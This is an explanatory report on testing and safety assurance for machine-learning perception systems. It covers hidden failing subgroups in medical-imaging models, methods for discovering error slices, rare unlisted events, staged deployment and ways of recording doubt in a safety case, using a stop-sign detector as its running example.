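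Li and colleagues' method can also correct for tests that oversample some inputs, as long as developers know by how much and the ratio of an input's frequency in operation to its frequency in the tests is limited. A developer can limit this ratio by drawing at least a tenth of the tests at random from ordinary operation. Without such a share, the tests could omit rare conditions that nobody thought to include, and weighting could not correct for their absence.

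### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Medical imaging has some of the clearest examples of hidden subgroups, because radiologists can re-examine old images and record features that the original data set left out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a model that looks for pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. A radiologist reviewed the model's errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition.

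The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the condition than to one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Four fifths of the cases in the test set had a drain, so the easier group dominated the overall result. The three figures do not quite fit together, since this mix should give about 0.91 if both groups were compared with the same healthy images. Still, the gap is large, and the model did worse on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

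The same researchers examined a hip-fracture model that found 98.1% of 643 fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. That is only about three more misses than expected at the overall rate, so the rate for subtle fractures is uncertain. But the overall rate would have stayed high even if the model had missed many more of them.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to search for such groups. An expert can list them in advance and label the test data accordingly, as the developers of the stop-sign table did for weather. This finds only groups the expert thought of, and a new treatment can make the list obsolete. An expert can also look for patterns in the model's errors, which is how the radiologist found the chest drains, but a rare group may produce too few errors to form a visible pattern.

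Software also clustered images that the model represents in similar ways. For pneumothorax, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so the method would have helped a radiologist find the problem. For bone X-rays, it did not separate cases of degenerative disease, although the model's AUC for them was 0.76, against 0.91 overall. These models date from 2019, but an average can hide a failing group in any model.

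### Searching for groups that nobody listed

Researchers have since developed many methods for finding failing groups. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines such a group as one whose average error exceeds the overall average by a set margin and whose members resemble each other. The resemblance is necessary because simply collecting the failures would produce a group with a 100% failure rate.

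Some methods search for weaknesses only along dimensions that people have chosen. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) uses software to record the chosen features of each image, because annotating large data sets by hand costs too much. Engineers can align these dimensions with the operational design domain and write a requirement in terms of the results. But the search cannot find a dimension that people left out. *BehaviorBox* (2025) explains that this limitation led researchers to look for clusters in the representations that models learn.

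*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) compared grouping by a known feature with automatic search, using real images with two artificial features, only one of which the analysts knew about. Grouping the images by the known feature missed much larger performance differences caused by the unknown one. The automatic search, which had no information about either feature, found groups that captured those differences. This is direct evidence that a careful analysis over an incomplete table can be falsely reassuring.

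A search based on a model's own representations may still miss a cause of failure. Training teaches networks to ignore variation that seems irrelevant, so images that differ in an important way may have similar representations. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (Halimi, Themyr and Abreu, 2026) therefore grouped X-rays by the balance between coarse and fine patterns. It compared these groups with random groups of the same sizes and with the same proportions of healthy and diseased patients. Performance varied more between the pattern-based groups than between the random ones, sometimes nearly twice as much.

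Halimi and colleagues work for AZmed, a medical-imaging company, and their paper was still under review. The images they identified as unusual did not always give worse results, and the researchers could not readily explain the differences by visible features or patients' characteristics. A developer could calculate the same measure for any new image, and so could use it to define a data class. But until someone traces a failing group to a cause, such as a particular scanner, an operator has no practical way to exclude that group.

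Any broad search will also produce false alarms. If developers test all 183 pairs of values in the stop-sign table for unusually poor performance at the 5% level, about nine will fail by chance even if the detector works equally well in all of them. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) lists groups of questions on which language models had error rates of up to 95%, but treats them as candidates, not confirmed findings. Developers should confirm a suspected group with new images before changing the partition.

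These methods are also hard to evaluate. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores a method by checking how many of the ten most typical images in a discovered group belong to a known failing group. A good score shows that the method can recover groups someone has already identified, but not what share of the unidentified groups it would find.

### Human descriptions and what the model perceives

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a 2024 position paper from the University of York, Ryan and McDermid question whether tables of human concepts are a sound basis for testing at all. People describe a road by its weather, signs and other road users, but a network processes arrays of numbers, and the conditions in which it fails may not match any of those terms. Their example is a detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus. Fog and rain, which are hard for people, may not be the hardest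 conditions for a network.

Ryan and McDermid argue that heavy reliance on a human description creates false confidence, and that collecting more data for it will at best "plug a few more holes". They propose examining the model to find the conditions in which it actually works, and translating the result into terms that safety engineers can use. Developers would retrain the model only if a gap were dangerous and the rest of the system could not compensate for it. They say they are unsure whether this is feasible, and they report no experiment. Retraining could also move the gaps, so developers would have to repeat the examination.

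The X-ray results support part of the argument because they link performance to an image property that ordinary records leave out. The street-art example is less conclusive, since developers could add "pictures of vehicles" to their description once they had seen the error. But it does show that developers may learn about a relevant feature only after a failure.

Human descriptions would be necessary even if engineers fully understood the model. A fleet operator can keep cars out of dense fog but not out of a region of the network's internal values. The best use of the York proposal is therefore to revise the human table. If developers examine the model and find that it fails on signs with a certain kind of reflection, they can add reflections as a dimension and measure how common they are.

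### Rare and unlisted events

Even a thorough search for gaps may reduce the risk only slightly if most of it comes from events that are each extremely rare. Philip Koopman, a researcher in self-driving car safety, has made this argument about finding and fixing problems through road testing. For example, suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every 10,000 miles on average in each of two invented environments.

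| | Few common surprises | Many rare surprises |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 10 | 10,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100,000 miles | 100 million miles |
| Surprises in a test of 1 million miles | 100 | 100 |
| Kinds that occur exactly once | 0 | About 99 |
| Share of future surprises that remain after fixing every kind seen | Almost none | About 99% |

The developers do the same amount of testing in both environments and correct every fault they find. This removes almost all of the danger in the first environment but only 1% of it in the second, where they correct about 100 separate faults. Good–Turing estimation distinguishes the two cases because surprises seen only once make up 99% of all surprises in the second and almost none in the first.

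Developers can respond to gaps in the partition by limiting the operating environment and the possible harm instead of trying to list every event. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, recommends restricting the complexity of the operating conditions and continuing to collect evidence after deployment. A slow shuttle on a fixed route will meet fewer kinds of unexpected event than a car that can drive anywhere, and it will have more time to stop. Changing the task can also help. For a system that must recognise pedestrians, the paper suggests detecting all obstacles, so that developers no longer need a complete description of a person.

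A monitor can catch some unlisted events if they look unusual or produce inconsistent outputs. It is less useful when a lorry is carrying new stop signs to a building site. Each sign looks normal and the detector correctly reports it, but the car should not stop for it.

Staged deployment limits how many people are exposed before developers discover a problem. Suppose a pilot fleet of ten cars passes 100,000 stop signs in a year without a dangerous failure. If these encounters are independent, the developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 3 in 100,000. At that upper limit, the full fleet of 1,000 cars, which would pass 10 million signs a year, would have about 300 dangerous failures a year. If the developers expanded to 100 cars first, that fleet would have about 30.

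If the vehicles, routes and rules stay the same, the pilot can therefore show that failures from events that happen once in a million signs are rare enough for the next stage, but not that the full fleet will be safe from them. The reply works best where a single failure does limited harm. If one unlisted event could kill many people, it is not acceptable to wait for it to appear in field data.

### Recording doubt in the safety case

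The developers can record a suspected gap as a defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which weaken the support for it. If a test shows that the detector misses signs in snow, the result rebuts the claim that it works in all weather. If the test set contains no snow, that only undercuts the claim, because the detector may still work in snow.

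Developers can answer an undercutting defeater with new evidence, such as a successful test in snow. If the test fails, they must improve the detector or narrow the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest looking for defeaters by building a counter-case intended to refute the claim. For the stop-sign table, a separate team could search accident reports for conditions that do not fit any class.

Some doubt about the partition's completeness usually remains, and Bloomfield and colleagues propose adding it to the uncertainty in the evidence. Suppose the tests give 95% confidence in a claim, and an assessor judges that there is a 10% chance the table omits an important dimension. If either problem could invalidate the claim, the total doubt is at most 5% + 10% = 15%, which leaves at least 85% confidence. More tests could reduce only the 5%. Bloomfield and colleagues call such calculations a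 research topic, and in many cases the assessor will simply judge whether the remaining doubt is acceptable.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* uses separate confidence arguments for three parts of a safety case. For the stop-sign detector, these arguments would address the following questions.

| Part of the safety case | Question for the confidence argument | Gap that could undermine it |
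|---|---|---|
| Context | Does the table describe the real operating conditions? | Missing dimension or value |
| Evidence | Are there enough test images, and are they in the right classes? | Too little evidence or wrong assignment |
| Inference | If the detector passes in each class, does it work throughout the class? | Hidden subgroup |

The paper also distinguishes uncertainty that statistics can measure from uncertainty about whether the underlying description is correct. A narrow confidence interval for recall in rain shows only that the first kind is small. If the table omits snow, even an accurate interval for rain gives no information about that gap.

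The Fraunhofer paper recommends that developers reassess the safety case when operation reveals an unknown cause of failure or contradicts an assumption, and that they restrict the system or remove it from service if the old argument no longer holds. Suppose the safety case assumes that 2% of signs fit no class. A random audit of 1,000 independent signs should then find about 20 of them. If it finds 35, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the developers should revise the table and recalculate the failure bound.

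The audit has to include signs the detector missed, which do not appear in its own records. The developers could find these by comparing the detector's output with a map of known signs, or by having people review a random sample of the video. If they change the model in response, they have to check that improving its performance in snow has not made it worse in rain.

### Can developers show that the partition is complete?

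Developers can show that a partition is complete relative to a list of dimensions, which is how *OpenODD* defines completeness, but they cannot prove that the list contains every dimension that affects the detector.

Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their driverless train. They add a search for unknown conditions that reduce performance, with the goal of showing "no unknown weaknesses". But the requirement they derive from this goal is much weaker, since the model only has to reach a set performance on a data set produced by the search. Meeting it shows that the model performs well enough on the examples found, but the model could still have weaknesses that the search missed.

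Evidence that a partition is complete is mostly evidence of how thoroughly the developers searched for relevant dimensions. An assessor can check whether they consulted people who know the roads, examined accident reports and errors, compared their list with published ones, and looked for hidden subgroups. Two teams working separately can also provide a rough estimate of how many dimensions are missing. If one team finds 20, the other finds 18, and 15 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 18/15 = 24. Together they have found 23, so about one is probably missing. This estimate is too low if both teams tend to overlook the same dimensions, as engineers with similar training often do.

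A diligent search does not make the conditions it misses any safer, so the developers should combine it with a random sample, to put an upper bound on the share of signs the table does not describe, and with restrictions that limit the harm when the detector fails. They could then claim, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of signs on the approved routes fall outside the table. This is weaker than a claim of completeness, but an assessor can test it by collecting another sample. It still depends on annotators recognising unfamiliar conditions, so at least some of them should describe the images before seeing the table.
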